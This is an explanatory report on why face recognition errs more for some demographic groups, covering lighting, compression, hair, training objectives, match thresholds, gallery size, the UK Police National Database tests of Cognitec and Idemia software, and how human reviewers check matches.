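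The darkest faces were about as common in the high-scoring pairs as in the other set, with either of two algorithms. They should have been more common in the high-scoring pairs if dark skin caused false matches. The researchers again found no clear difference after correcting the colours using the grey background, bringing in six raters and adding an automatic measure of skin tone.

Almost none of the men were rated I or II, so the experiment can't show how a pale group would compare with a dark one. But it does make skin tone unlikely to be the main cause of Black Americans' higher false match rates. This fits with the many false matches among East Asian women, who often have light skin.

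### Photographs that lose the face

Skin colour has a clearer role in false negatives, because cameras can under-expose dark skin and over-expose fair skin. Grother and colleagues note that many official photographs come from cameras that do not set the exposure by detecting the face.

In *Face Recognition Accuracy Across Demographics* (2022), Wu, Albiero and colleagues found a large difference in facial brightness between African American and white people, even in controlled photographs. Faces that were too dark or too bright carried less information, and two pictures with very different brightness had lower similarity scores. They recommend adjusting the lighting for each person, which takes some care because dark skin can also be over-exposed. Glare on one African American person's forehead, nose and cheeks led an automatic rating to place most of that person's 150 photographs in the three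 lightest skin types.

Better lighting would close part of the gap. *Lights, Camera, Matching* (2025) reports that the performance gap between groups shrank by about 30% to 58% when the two pictures in a pair were nearly equal in brightness, when pictures that appeared over-exposed were excluded, or when the groups' pairs had similar patterns of brightness. Photographers can control the lighting for passports and mugshots, but police can't change how a scene was lit in a still from a shop's camera.

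Besides exposure and camera height, ageing between photographs strongly affects false negatives. This can look like a racial difference if the police rephotograph one group sooner than another. Grother and colleagues suggested this as a possible explanation for their finding that Black Americans had the lowest false negative rates in mugshots.

Lossy compression discards detail to make image files smaller. Yucer, Poyser and colleagues (2022), in *Does lossy image compression affect racial bias within face recognition?*, found that common methods such as JPEG harmed recognition more for some groups, including people with darker skin, by up to 34.55%. Part of the problem was chroma subsampling, which stores colour more coarsely than brightness. Turning it off improved the rate of false matches (false positives) by up to 15.95%.

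Hurtik and Sochor (2026), in *Toward Sub-1 kB Identity-Preserving Face Compression*, tested much harsher compression for the company Innovatrics, shrinking each face image to 1,024 bytes or less to fit in a barcode on an identity document. An older format, JPEG 2000, widened the gap in equal error rates between skin tones by 3.4 to 5.0 percentage points with three recognition systems. Every other format widened it by at most 1.7 points. The errors did not rise steadily from lighter to darker skin, which does not fit well with Yucer and colleagues' result. The choice of format seems to matter more than skin tone, at least at that size.

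### Hair, make-up and the gap between women and men

Training data with too few women is an obvious possible cause of women's higher rates of both errors. *How Does Gender Balance In Training Data Affect Face Recognition Accuracy?* (2020) describes an experiment that varied the share of women across seven training sets, five of which had the same total number of people and pictures. The table shows the percentage of same-person pairs accepted at a false match rate of 1 in 100,000, for white people in MORPH with the best-performing training method.

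| Women's share of training data | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90.91 | 97.71 |
| 75% | 98.59 | 97.57 |
| 50% | 99.24 | 97.45 |
| 25% | 99.21 | 96.51 |
| 0% | 99.50 | 94.94 |

When trained on equal numbers of women and men, the network still missed 2.55% of women's matches and 0.76% of men's. The gap was smallest with three women for every man, but overall accuracy was slightly lower than with equal numbers. For African Americans, average accuracy was highest when men made up three-quarters of the training data.

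If adding women to the training data does not close the gap, part of it may come from the test pictures. Albiero, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Gendered Differences in Face Recognition Accuracy*, measured how much of each cropped picture showed the face. In the MORPH dataset, the face typically filled 25% to 45% of the picture for women and 45% to 70% for men, because women's hair more often covers the ears and the sides of the face, and their faces are smaller on average.

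The researchers then masked the outer parts of all the pictures and paired each woman's picture with a man's in which nearly the same area was visible. For white and African American people, women's false non-match rate (FNMR) fell to the men's level or slightly below. In a collection of Asian celebrities, the gap narrowed but remained. The software stayed the same, so its training can't explain the change. Balancing the pictures for make-up, which was much more common among the celebrities than in the mugshots, lowered women's FNMR further.

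Women's false match rate was still higher. Albiero and colleagues suggest that two women's faces are inherently more alike than two men's. In *The Gender Gap in Face Recognition Accuracy Is a Hairy Problem*, Bhatta, Albiero and colleagues (2022) instead propose that two men tend to look less alike because only some men have beards, and beards come in many styles. When they balanced the pictures for how hair covered the face, the overall gap in accuracy largely disappeared, with two algorithms and for both white and African American people.

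Beards can also distort comparisons between races. *Can the accuracy bias by facial hairstyle be reduced* (2024) reports that beards affect scores differently by race, so a researcher could mistake a difference in facial hair for racial bias. More training data improved recognition but widened the accuracy gap between facial hairstyles.

There is less evidence that face shape explains the gap between men and women. Men's faces are longer on average and vary more in height, which might make them easier to tell apart. *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* measured 1,618 three-dimensional scans of 583 women and 480 men. Splitting the faces by width made no clear difference to the scores, and neither balancing the variation in height nor matching men and women on the ratio of width to height narrowed the gap. Earlier experiments by Albiero also found that facial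 expression and a downward-looking camera had little effect.

### Which explanation fits which gap

Anatomy must contribute to false matches. Every algorithm in NIST's tests wrongly matched identical twins at any practical threshold, and siblings share enough genes to raise their similarity scores too. But this limit depends on which features the software compares. A 2004 patent describes a way to tell twins apart by skin texture, but this requires sharper images than most systems use.

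Training data explains the racial gap better than similarity between faces does. If East Asian faces were harder simply because they resembled one another more, they would be hard for every algorithm, but they are not hard for several Chinese ones. Grother and colleagues found no such clear exception for sex, with women having two to five times as many false positives as men across most algorithms and collections. This makes anatomy, or habits common to many countries, such as growing beards, a more plausible explanation for the gap between the sexes than for the racial one.

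Photo quality is the strongest explanation for group differences in missed matches, but it can't fully explain the differences in false matches, which occur even with excellent pictures.

Developers also choose what a network is trained to optimise. Grother and colleagues observe that companies entering NIST's tests have mainly had an incentive to reduce false negatives overall, which gives them little reason to even out false positives between groups. Idemia, whose search algorithms have unusually small gaps, described in 2018 how it had changed its cost function, the formula that measures the network's error during training. This suggests that the choice of cost function matters, though outsiders can't separate its effect from that of Idemia's data.

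Age remains the least explained. It produced the largest jump in the Innovatrics example, yet the training experiments here varied only race or sex.

### Changing the training objective

Linghu and colleagues' method, DeSCon, adds a second term to the ArcFace loss function. The version that reduced the gaps most consistently, DeSCon-Hard, compares the pictures within each training batch of 256. For each picture, it finds the ten most similar pictures of other people of the same ethnicity and trains the network to treat them as less similar to it, because these pairs are the most likely to become false matches. The developer needs ethnicity labels during training, but the finished system doesn't use them. Training took less than 1% longer.

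They trained two sizes of network on 1.3 million pictures of about 28,000 people, split evenly between four ethnic groups, and tested the networks at the same threshold for everyone. They measured inequality between the groups with the Gini coefficient of their false match rates, rescaled so that 1 means one group has all the false matches. The true match rate is the share of same-person pairs accepted, or 100% minus the false non-match rate (FNMR).

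| Test set and network | Gini, ArcFace | Gini, DeSCon-Hard | True match rate, ArcFace | True match rate, DeSCon-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RFW, smaller | 0.637 | 0.577 | 74.1% | 74.7% |
| RFW, larger | 0.879 | 0.637 | 75.4% | 75.8% |
| BFW, smaller | 0.440 | 0.418 | 76.6% | 77.4% |
| BFW, larger | 0.641 | 0.344 | 78.0% | 79.9% |
| VGGFace2, smaller | 0.789 | 0.767 | 87.0% | 87.2% |
| VGGFace2, larger | 0.865 | 0.798 | 87.9% | 88.0% |

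DeSCon-Hard reduced inequality in all six comparisons without lowering the true match rate. Accuracy fell on some standard benchmarks, by at most 0.4 percentage points with the smaller network, and rose by about half a point on a harder one.

It is less certain how much fairer this made the system. The RFW coefficients differ by multiples of about 0.06, as they would if roughly 11 false matches were shared among four equal groups. The improvement from 0.637 to 0.577 is one such step, so it could have come from a single false match falling in a different group. The VGGFace2 results should be more reliable, because Linghu and colleagues compared all the pictures within each group. On that dataset the coefficient fell by only 3% with the smaller network and 8% with the larger one, and the false matches were still shared very unevenly among the groups.

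Better accuracy may not close the gap by itself. In the ArcFace columns, the larger network had both a higher true match rate and more unequal false matches between groups on all three test sets.

Linghu and colleagues also trained the smaller ArcFace network on a larger, unbalanced collection. Its coefficient on BFW was 0.820, compared with 0.440 after balanced training. On RFW it was 0.637 either way, though there were so few false matches that a difference could easily have been missed. DeSCon-Hard lowered the unbalanced network's coefficient on BFW to 0.662 with almost no change in the true match rate. That reduction was less than half the difference between unbalanced and balanced training.

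Older remedies did worse when Linghu and colleagues rebuilt and retested them. With the smaller network, RamFace and MixFairFace produced false matches on VGGFace2 that were more unequal between groups than those of plain ArcFace. MixFairFace was good at evening out missed matches, but its true match rate on the harder benchmark was 73.4%, compared with 90.9% for ArcFace.

Another approach leaves the network unchanged and removes information about sex or ethnicity from the embeddings it produces. *TEMPER* (Öztürk, Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues, 2026) presents such a method, developed mainly to protect privacy. When an attacker could guess a person's sex from the embedding at most 52.5% of the time, close to chance, the method kept a true match rate of 82.4%, compared with 76.7% for the best earlier method. Removing sex or ethnicity brought the groups' false match rates closer together but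 raised the false non-match rate. Some loss of accuracy is unavoidable, because an embedding that identified a person perfectly would also reveal that person's sex to anyone who knew who it was.

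## How the match threshold and the database decide who is wrongly matched

A false match rate (FMR) of one in a million is very good for a phone, which only has to distinguish its owner from a stranger. In a police search, the software may repeat the comparison for every photograph in a database of millions. Whether an innocent person appears on the candidate list depends on the match threshold, the size of the database, and how many people in it resemble the person in the probe image.

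### How a small rate grows in a large gallery

Suppose an officer searches for someone who is not in the gallery. The search returns nobody only if every comparison scores below the threshold. One comparison does so with probability 1 − FMR. If the comparisons are independent of one another, all N of them do so with probability (1 − FMR)ᴺ, and the false positive identification rate (FPIR) is what is left over:

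FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)ᴺ

When N × FMR is much smaller than 1, the FPIR is very close to N × FMR, so a gallery ten times as large makes a false match about ten times as likely. With an FMR of one in a million and 500 people in the gallery, the FPIR is about 1 in 2,000. With 180,000 photographs, this approximation gives 18% and the exact formula gives 16.5%.

Britain's Police National Database is far larger. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of a test of its search software gives about 19 million custody photographs, while POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, gives over 16.5 million facial records. With 19 million photographs and the same FMR, the shortcut gives 19, which is the average number of wrong photographs that would reach the threshold in each search rather than a probability. The chance that none would is about 1 in 180 million. Keeping the FPIR at 1% in a gallery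 of that size would take an FMR of about 1 in 1.9 billion. According to NIST, the usual remedy is to raise the threshold as the gallery grows.

Real comparisons are not quite independent. A police gallery often holds several photographs of one person, and if one of them resembles the probe, the others probably do too. Some people also have faces that the software confuses with those of many other people. Both effects concentrate the false matches in fewer searches, so the formula tends to overstate how many searches return a false match, though not the total number of false matches.

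### When groups have different rates

NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates*, a short technical note from 2022, extends the calculation to several groups. For a person from group i, multiply the rate at which the software confuses group i with each other group by the number of gallery entries from that group, do the same for group i itself, and add up the results:

FPIRᵢ ≈ FMRᵢ₁ × n₁ + FMRᵢ₂ × n₂ + …

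Multiplying the FPIR by the number of searches for people from group i gives the expected number of false positives.

NIST works through an example with a gallery of 100,000 people, and assumes that the software never confuses a woman with a man.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Gallery entries | 20,000 | 80,000 |
| FMR | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| FPIR, by the shortcut | 0.2 | 0.008 |
| False positives in 1,000 searches | 200 | 8 |

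The exact formula gives 0.18 for women, so the shortcut is tolerable. The software is 100 times as likely to confuse two women as two men, but a search for a woman is only 25 times as likely to produce a false positive, because the gallery holds four men for every woman. If the police search for equal numbers of each sex, women account for 96% of the false positives. The police would have to run 25 searches for men for every search for a woman to get equal numbers of false positives for each sex.

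Equal false match rates would not guarantee equal outcomes either. If an algorithm had the same FMR for every group and only confused people within the same group, the number of false positives in a group would be the FMR times the group's gallery entries times the searches for its members. If the police then doubled both the number of photographs they held of a group and the number of searches for its members, its false positives would quadruple without any bias in the software. Fingerprint and iris recognition are thought to avoid this problem, because two people from the same group are no more likely to have similar prints or irises than two people from different groups.

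Most lookalikes come from the same group, but not all. In NIST's search test, false matches between people from different regions were generally at least ten times rarer than false matches between people from the same region. However, the test only included regions that are far apart, and the populations of most cities are not so clearly separated. NIST also found significant rates of false matches between males and females aged 12 to 20.

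### Search software that breaks the formula

Most search algorithms compare the probe with every face in the gallery, as the formula requires. NIST wrote in 2022 that a "significant minority" of algorithms do not behave as the formula predicts.

Some algorithms make all the comparisons and then adjust each score in light of the others. In NIST's illustration, the best score rises from 9.810 to 10.000, while the next two fall from 6.626 to 5.026 and from 6.023 to 4.823. Some developers use these adjustments to stop the highest scores between different people from rising as the gallery grows. The false positive identification rate (FPIR) then stays roughly constant however many people the police add, and the differences between groups shrink.

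Other algorithms skip most of the comparisons. They arrange the gallery in advance, for example as a network of links between similar faces, which the search follows towards the closest matches. This makes searching faster, but deleting a person can be complicated, and a score may depend on who else is in the gallery. NIST advises testing such software by running searches, because one-to-one results can't predict how it will perform in them.

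### When most alerts are wrong

A low FPIR does not mean that most matches are correct. NIST gives the example of a casino that keeps a watchlist of 500 known cheats and scans 10,000 visitors a day. At an FMR of one in a million, the FPIR is 1 in 2,000, so the casino can expect five false alerts a day.

The share of alerts that are wrong also depends on how many cheats walk in. Suppose one does each day, and the software recognises cheats nine times out of ten. Over ten days there will be 50 false alerts and 9 true ones, so 85% of the alerts will be wrong. If ten cheats came in each day, there would still be 50 false alerts but 90 true ones, and 36% would be wrong, even though the software's error rates were the same. A defender of the software could therefore correctly quote the 1 in 2,000, and a critic the 85%.

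A demographic differential makes this worse for some people. If the visitors and the cheats all belonged to a group with ten times the FMR, there would be about 500 false alerts for every 9 true ones, and 98% of the alerts would be wrong. Staff could not tell from an alert that it was so much less likely to be correct.

Police can do much better than the casino on false alerts and still make few or no arrests as a result. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reported that rail police in London scanned more than 500,000 faces with live face recognition, with one false match and no arrests directly from the technology. Calculating the share of alerts that were correct would also require the number of true alerts.

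### The software behind Britain's Police National Database

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports a test of the Cognitec software that British police use to search the national database. The laboratory used the same 401 volunteers and the same searches as in its test of Idemia's algorithm, again with a gallery of about 180,000 images.

Without a threshold, Cognitec did almost as well as Idemia. It ranked the right person first in 3,510 searches and second in two more, and could not process the remaining photograph. With a threshold, it made errors at every setting. The table shows the overall rates and those for some of the groups with the highest and lowest rates.

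| Threshold | FPIR, everyone | FPIR, Black women | FPIR, white men | Right person missed, everyone | Missed, Black men | Missed, Asian men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 32.6% | 71.6% | 8.4% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 0.75 | 13.1% | 38.5% | 1.6% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.0% | 1.0% | 1.1% | 0.4% |
| 0.85 | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 2.6% | 4.7% | 0.4% |
| 0.90 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 8.1% | 17.0% | 1.0% |

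The threshold determines both how many errors there are and which group has the most. At a threshold of 0.8, the false positive identification rate (FPIR) was 0.04% for white volunteers, 4.0% for Asian volunteers and 5.5% for Black volunteers. At 0.9 there were no false positives, but the software found the right person in only 83% of searches for Black men, compared with 99% for Asian men.

The Home Office says that at the setting the police use, the software returns the true match in over 99% of searches. That is consistent with a threshold of about 0.8 or lower, but not with 0.85 or 0.9. The Home Office also says the software is more likely to wrongly include people from some groups in its results "in a limited set of circumstances". The main one is a search for someone who is not in the database, and an officer with a photograph of a stranger can't know beforehand whether that person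 is in it.

The share of leads that are false also depends on the base rate, which is how often the person searched for is in the gallery. Suppose that one in ten is. In 1,000 searches for Black women at a threshold of 0.8, the software would find about 99 of the 100 women who are in the gallery and return a wrong person in about 89 of the other 900 searches. Nearly half of the searches that returned anyone would therefore produce only a false lead. For white women, the same calculation gives about 99 correct results and one false one. If half the people searched for were in the gallery, the share of false leads for Black women would drop to about 9%.

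### How far to trust the group figures

The laboratory gives each rate a standard error, which measures how much the rate would vary by chance with a different set of volunteers. The true value usually lies within about two standard errors of the measured one.

| Group | Volunteers | FPIR at 0.8 (standard error) | Right person found at 0.9 (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 53 | 3.0% (0.9) | 96.9% (1.0) |
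| Asian men | 45 | 5.3% (2.2) | 99.0% (0.5) |
| Black women | 60 | 9.9% (2.6) | 90.1% (2.1) |
| Black men | 51 | 0.4% (0.3) | 83.0% (2.9) |
| White women | 82 | 0.1% (0.1) | 92.1% (1.3) |
| White men | 86 | 0.0% (0.0) | 90.5% (1.5) |

The true FPIR for Black women could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 15%, but even 5% is far above the rate for white volunteers or for Black men. The laboratory found no significant difference between Black and Asian volunteers overall, or between Asian women and Asian men.

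The false positive rate was 5.5% for Black volunteers and 0.04% for white ones, a ratio of over 100. That ratio is close to meaningless because the standard error of the white figure is as large as the figure itself, as it would be if every false match among white volunteers came from one person. The ratio also depends heavily on the threshold. At 0.7, the rates were 51.0% and 11.6%, so the ratio was only 4.4, although the gap in percentage points was much bigger.

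The differences in missed matches are less certain. The laboratory reports that, at a threshold of 0.9, the software found white volunteers significantly more often than Black volunteers (p = 0.033, meaning a gap that large would arise by chance about 3% of the time if there were no real difference). But the laboratory ran nine tests on those figures without correcting for their number, and the strictest common correction would require a p-value below about 0.006. Under that correction, the gap between Asian and Black volunteers is still clearly significant, but the gaps between white and Black volunteers and between Black women and Black men (p = 0.051) are not.

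Age made a large difference too. At a threshold of 0.8, the FPIR was 5.2% for volunteers aged 21 to 29 and 0.1% for those aged 42 to 76. About a quarter of the gallery images showed people over 40, and a similar share showed people aged 22 to 31, but the older group covered a much wider range of ages, so an older volunteer had fewer faces of a similar age to be mistaken for. That might make the rate a few times lower, but hardly fifty times lower.

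The volunteers were mostly actors and extras from agencies, plus some police cadets under 18. When a result looked odd, the testers could mark the eyes by hand and search again, which they did for 28 photographs. A police operator can do the same, but a still from a security camera may not show the eyes clearly. The figures for ethnic groups exclude the 24 volunteers of mixed or other ethnicity.

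The test's most serious limit is probably the size of its gallery, because the national database is about 100 times as large. As with Idemia, the true false positive rate at 0.9 could be as high as about 1 in 1,300 even though the test found no false positives. If Cognitec's software follows the simple formula, up to about 8% of national database searches for people who aren't in it could return someone at that threshold. At 0.8, where the test did produce false positives, the rates would be much higher.

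### Who the police search for

A false positive in a retrospective search wrongly identifies someone in the gallery, so the National Physical Laboratory also counted which groups the wrongly returned people belonged to. It then recalculated the results as if the mix of searches had matched either the population or the numbers of arrests up to March 2022. The next table uses the arrest-based mix and covers only searches for people who are not in the gallery.

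| Group | Share of searches | Share of top candidates, no threshold | Share of top candidates, threshold 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 0.7% | 4% | 4% |
| Asian men | 7% | 19% | 27% |
| Black women | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| Black men | 9% | 10% | 16% |
| White women | 13% | 16% | 14% |
| White men | 69% | 47% | 29% |

At a match threshold of 0.7, Black women made up 9% of the top-ranked false candidates, although they were the subjects of only about 1% of the searches. White men made up 29% of those candidates and were the subjects of 69% of the searches. The threshold shortens the lists for everyone, and only about 13% of these searches still return anybody, but it makes the remaining false candidates less representative of the people the police were looking for.

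Some of those Black women must have appeared in searches for other people. Multiplying each group's share of searches by its FPIR suggests that searches for Black women account for only about 5% of the false positives. Searches also match people across groups when there is no threshold. White men are the subjects of 69% of the searches but only 47% of the top candidates, so in at least about a third of searches for a white man, the closest face belonged to someone from another group.

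The laboratory concluded that the mix of people searched for can have a larger effect than bias in the algorithm. With equal numbers of searches for all six groups, Black women made up 37% of the top candidates at a threshold of 0.7 and white men 4%. With the arrest-based mix, the figures were 9% and 29%. The conclusion is right for the totals, but the mix doesn't change how reliable a search for a particular person is. When the person was not in the database, a search for a Black woman still returned someone 71.6% of the time, compared with 8.4% for a white man.

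The reweighting also changes only the searches. The gallery still holds about 30,000 images from each of the six groups, and no police database is so evenly divided. If the 19 million photographs in the national database were divided in the same way as arrests, about 190,000 would show Black women and 13 million would show white men, about 6 times and over 400 times as many as in the test. False positives would then rise much more steeply in searches for white men. At a given threshold, the gap between the groups should be narrower than in the test, with far more errors overall.

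Arrests are also disproportionate to population. Among Asian, Black and white people in England and Wales, Black people account for 9.6% of the arrests in these figures but only about 4.2% of the population, a ratio of about 2.3. If both the gallery and the searches reflect arrests, this disproportion applies twice, as in the example of the imaginary unbiased algorithm. Black people would then have about five times as many false matches (2.3 × 2.3) as they would if the police arrested and searched for them in proportion to their numbers. Better software could reduce the number of false matches without changing this ratio.

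### The Idemia replacement

The Home Office has bought Idemia's algorithm for a new national service and planned to begin operational testing in early 2026. The algorithm made no errors on these photographs at thresholds from 3,052 to 3,981. Its scores run on a different scale from Cognitec's, so the fairest comparison is between settings with similar overall error rates. The table compares the FPIR for Cognitec at 0.8, where the overall rate was 2.7%, with NPL's figures for Idemia at 2,212, where it was 2.0%.

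| Group | Cognitec | Idemia |
|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 3.0% | 2.1% |
| Asian men | 5.3% | 2.8% |
| Black women | 9.9% | 3.8% |
| Black men | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| White women | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| White men | 0.0% | 1.9% |

Idemia's FPIR varies much less between groups than Cognitec's. At this setting, it is higher than Cognitec's for white people and Black men, but much lower for Black women and Asian men. Nobody would need this setting for photographs as good as these, because a higher threshold removes the false positives altogether.

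Idemia also misses people at very high thresholds, including 18.0% of Black women, 11.2% of Black men and 2.8% of Asian men at 8,640. Both products missed Black people most often, but Cognitec missed Black men the most and Idemia missed Black women the most, which makes it harder to attribute the misses to the photographs alone.

NPL found no significant difference between ethnic groups in Idemia's false positives at any threshold where it tested for one, but this does not show that the rates are equal. At a threshold of 2,010, the FPIR was 9.1% for Black women and 3.2% for white women, with standard errors of 2.3 and 1.2 points, and NPL's test across all six groups gave p = 0.068. NPL counts a system as equitable if the differences between groups are not statistically significant. A test with fewer volunteers is less likely to detect a difference, so a system is more likely to pass it. In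 NIST's much larger search test, Idemia's rates differed by a factor of eight.

There may be no error-free range of thresholds in the full database. Idemia's FPIR fell from 10% at a threshold of 1,860 to 1% at 2,343. If every further 480 points or so also cut the FPIR to a tenth, and if the software follows the simple formula, a gallery 100 times as large would need a threshold almost 1,000 points higher for the same FPIR. The bottom of the range would move from 3,052 to about 4,000, just above the score at which the first genuine matches are lost. With good photographs, this would matter little, because Idemia missed only 1% of people even at 6,040. With poor photographs, genuine matches would score lower, and the police would have to accept more false matches or more missed ones.

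The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the Idemia test says that the recommended settings will be based on NPL's results and other evidence, but that the police can later change them as a matter of operational policy. Even with a fairer algorithm, how fair the searches are will therefore depend on the settings the police use.

### Setting the threshold for the worst-affected group

A supplier usually recommends a threshold after trials on its own photographs. If those trials include few people from a group with a high FMR, the buyer will get a higher rate of false positives than the supplier measured. NIST advises buyers to run many searches on the system they will use, and to set the threshold so that the FPIR is acceptable even for the group with the highest rate.

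For Cognitec on the test gallery, Black women have the highest FPIR. A police force that wanted an FPIR of about 1% for everybody would need a threshold of about 0.85, where the rate for Black women is 1.2%. When the right person is in the gallery, the system would miss them 2.6% of the time, up from 1.0% at a threshold of 0.8. The higher threshold still looks worthwhile, because forces run about 25,000 searches of the national database each month, so each percentage point of FPIR could mean up to 250 searches a month that return only wrong people.

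Raising the threshold further, from 0.85 to 0.9, removes the last false positives, but misses rise from 4.7% to 17.0% for Black men and only from 0.4% to 1.0% for Asian men. The police would no longer put innocent Black women on the list, but they would more often fail to identify Black men who had committed crimes. Victims of the unsolved crimes might object, but some people would still prefer the higher threshold because the police have other methods when they miss a lead, whereas a false lead can put someone in a cell.

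Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reported that British forces objected to a stricter match threshold because it gave them fewer potential suspects. A force can also search without a threshold.

### A separate threshold for each group

A strict threshold for everyone misses people unnecessarily if only some groups need it. With Cognitec, a threshold of 0.85 for Black women and 0.75 for white men would give them similar FPIRs, 1.2% and 1.6%. Compared with using 0.85 for everyone, the police would miss 0.7% of white men instead of 3.0%, and Black women would face no higher risk of a false match.

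The police don't know who is in the probe image, so an officer or a second program would first have to guess the person's sex and ethnicity to choose a threshold. *Gender Shades* found that one program got the sex wrong for over a third of darker-skinned women, which suggests that such guesses could be unreliable. A wrong guess would apply the wrong threshold to the people that separate thresholds were meant to protect.

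Police could instead set the threshold according to the sex and ethnicity of the person in the gallery, which are often on record. In a retrospective search, that is also the person a false match would harm. But then, of two candidates with the same score, one might be passed to an investigator and the other not because of their recorded ethnicity. A force might find that hard to defend in public, even if it meant to equalise errors between groups.

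It is also unclear which groups should have their own threshold. At a threshold of 0.8, the false positive identification rate (FPIR) was 0.4% for Black men and 9.9% for Black women, so a single setting for Black people would be badly wrong for either men or women. Age matters as well, and people of mixed ethnicity fit none of the categories. Narrower groups contain fewer people to calibrate on, and even with 60 Black women, the estimate was uncertain by several percentage points.

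Even with equal false positive rates, miss rates would still differ between groups. At the two thresholds in the example, the software would miss 2.0% of Black women and 0.7% of white men. Adjusting the thresholds can equalise both kinds of error only if the algorithm distinguishes true matches from false ones equally well in each group.

Algorithms that adjust scores to the gallery offer some of the same benefit without racial labels. They can in effect raise the match threshold for a face that has many close lookalikes in the database, whatever group the person belongs to. NIST reports that algorithms that keep the FPIR steady in this way also reduce its variation between groups.

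## How people check a computer's match, and why they miss its mistakes

Police forces usually answer worries about false matches by saying that the software only makes suggestions and a trained person decides. Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images*, describe this as the standard workflow, in which an examiner looks through the highest-ranked faces and makes the final selection. If examiners rejected nearly every wrong face, the software's uneven error rates would matter much less. In experiments, people reject most false matches, but they do worst on the pairs the software scores highest.

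### Why the wrong faces look right

Two random strangers are usually easy to tell apart. The reviewer's task is harder when the person sought isn't in the police gallery, because the reviewer is then comparing that person with the best lookalike from perhaps millions of faces.

When software mistakes two strangers for the same person, a human reviewer is likely to make the same mistake, because people and software mostly agree about which faces are alike. The University of Notre Dame's *Is AI better at recognizing faces than you are?* (2026) describes this agreement in a comparison of several algorithms with the judgements of 4,000 people. The people who were best at recognising faces agreed with the software most closely. A reviewer can still notice a scar or a tattoo that an algorithm ignores.

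Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, measured how often people miss a computer's false matches. They ran four commercial algorithms of similar accuracy on good portraits of about 2,090 people, making nearly 9 million comparisons. For each algorithm, they found the score thresholds that gave a false match rate (FMR) of 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10,000, 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million. These four thresholds formed three bands of scores, and from each band they took the three highest-scoring pairs of different people.

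The researchers gave the 801 volunteers no training. Each volunteer saw those nine pairs for one algorithm, mixed with three genuine pairs, and rated every pair on a seven-point scale from certainly different to certainly the same.

| Strangers' score lies between the thresholds for an FMR of | Share of ratings that called them the same person |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 | 8.5% |
| 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 | about 10% |
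| 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million | 21% |

A stricter threshold thus leaves the reviewer with fewer false matches, but they are harder to spot. It is still worth having, because moving from an FMR of 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000 removes 99% of the false matches. Reviewers' error rate on the rest rises to about two and a half times what it was, so roughly 40 times fewer mistakes get past both checks. But a police force can't assume that reviewers who catch nine false matches in ten at a loose setting will do the same at a strict one.

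The choice of algorithm mattered too. In the strictest band, volunteers accepted about 17% of the false matches from two of the algorithms and about 29% of those from the worst, based on the paper's sensitivity figures. Edakoth and colleagues suggest that buyers should test both how many errors an algorithm makes and how well people catch them. That seems sensible, but each algorithm supplied only three pairs per band, so one or two unusually similar pairs could account for much of the difference.

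The volunteers also rejected a third of the genuine pairs, counting "not sure" as a rejection. Nine of every 12 pairs showed different people, which may have made the volunteers more inclined to say "different". Police reviewers would probably accept more false matches than these volunteers did, at least without training, because the study's photographs were excellent, nobody told the volunteers what the software had decided, and a real gallery would contain closer lookalikes than a collection of about 2,090 people.

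### Long lists and passport officers

Reviewing a candidate list is harder than judging one pair of photographs. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, used an older product from Cognitec, which also supplies the software for Britain's Police National Database. The product searched more than a million Australian passport photographs and returned eight candidates for each probe. Half of the lists included an earlier photograph of the right person, taken about ten years before the probe for adults. Students gave the correct answer for only 45% of adults and 39% of children.

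Better software may not make checking a match easier. Argueta and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Eden Clothier and others in which a more accurate algorithm made examiners less accurate, because the wrong faces on its lists were more convincing. They also cite a 2018 study by Rebecca Heyer and others, who gave examiners lists of 10, 50 and 100 faces. With longer lists, examiners chose the wrong person more often and found the right one less often.

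Experience alone doesn't seem to help. Ordinary people make mistakes on 10% to 30% of pairs of unfamiliar faces in standard tests, according to *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching*, White, Kemp and colleagues (2014) found that passport officers accepted 14% of photographs that showed someone other than the person in front of them. The officers did no better than students, however long they had been in the job. In the 2015 study, 24 officers who reviewed candidate lists as part of their daily work also did no better than untrained people.

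Seven specialist examiners in that study, who had more training and spent much of their day comparing faces, were 20 percentage points more accurate. Some people, whom psychologists call super-recognisers, reach a similar level through natural ability. *Selecting police super-recognisers* reports that they were about as accurate as professional examiners, but far more accurate when everyone had only two seconds to look.

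Hahn, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Forensic facial examiners versus super-recognizers*, found that forensic examiners used the whole scale of answers, while super-recognisers leaned towards high confidence. A detective who is told that a match is certain may see less reason to look for more evidence than one who is told it is probable.

Few people who run police searches belong to either group. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025) cites a US government audit which found that only 5% of the FBI agents who used face recognition had completed formal training. Untrained staff across seven federal agencies had run nearly 60,000 searches.

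If skilled reviewers rejected the same share of the software's false matches for every group, the groups with the most false matches would benefit most. The difference between groups would shrink, but the ratio would stay the same.

### Deferring to the computer

A police reviewer knows that the software has already picked out the face, unlike Edakoth and colleagues' volunteers. In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) asked 376 volunteers to rate how similar pairs of faces were. Seeing an earlier verdict on a pair shifted their ratings towards it, and the shift was the same whether they thought the verdict came from a computer or a person.

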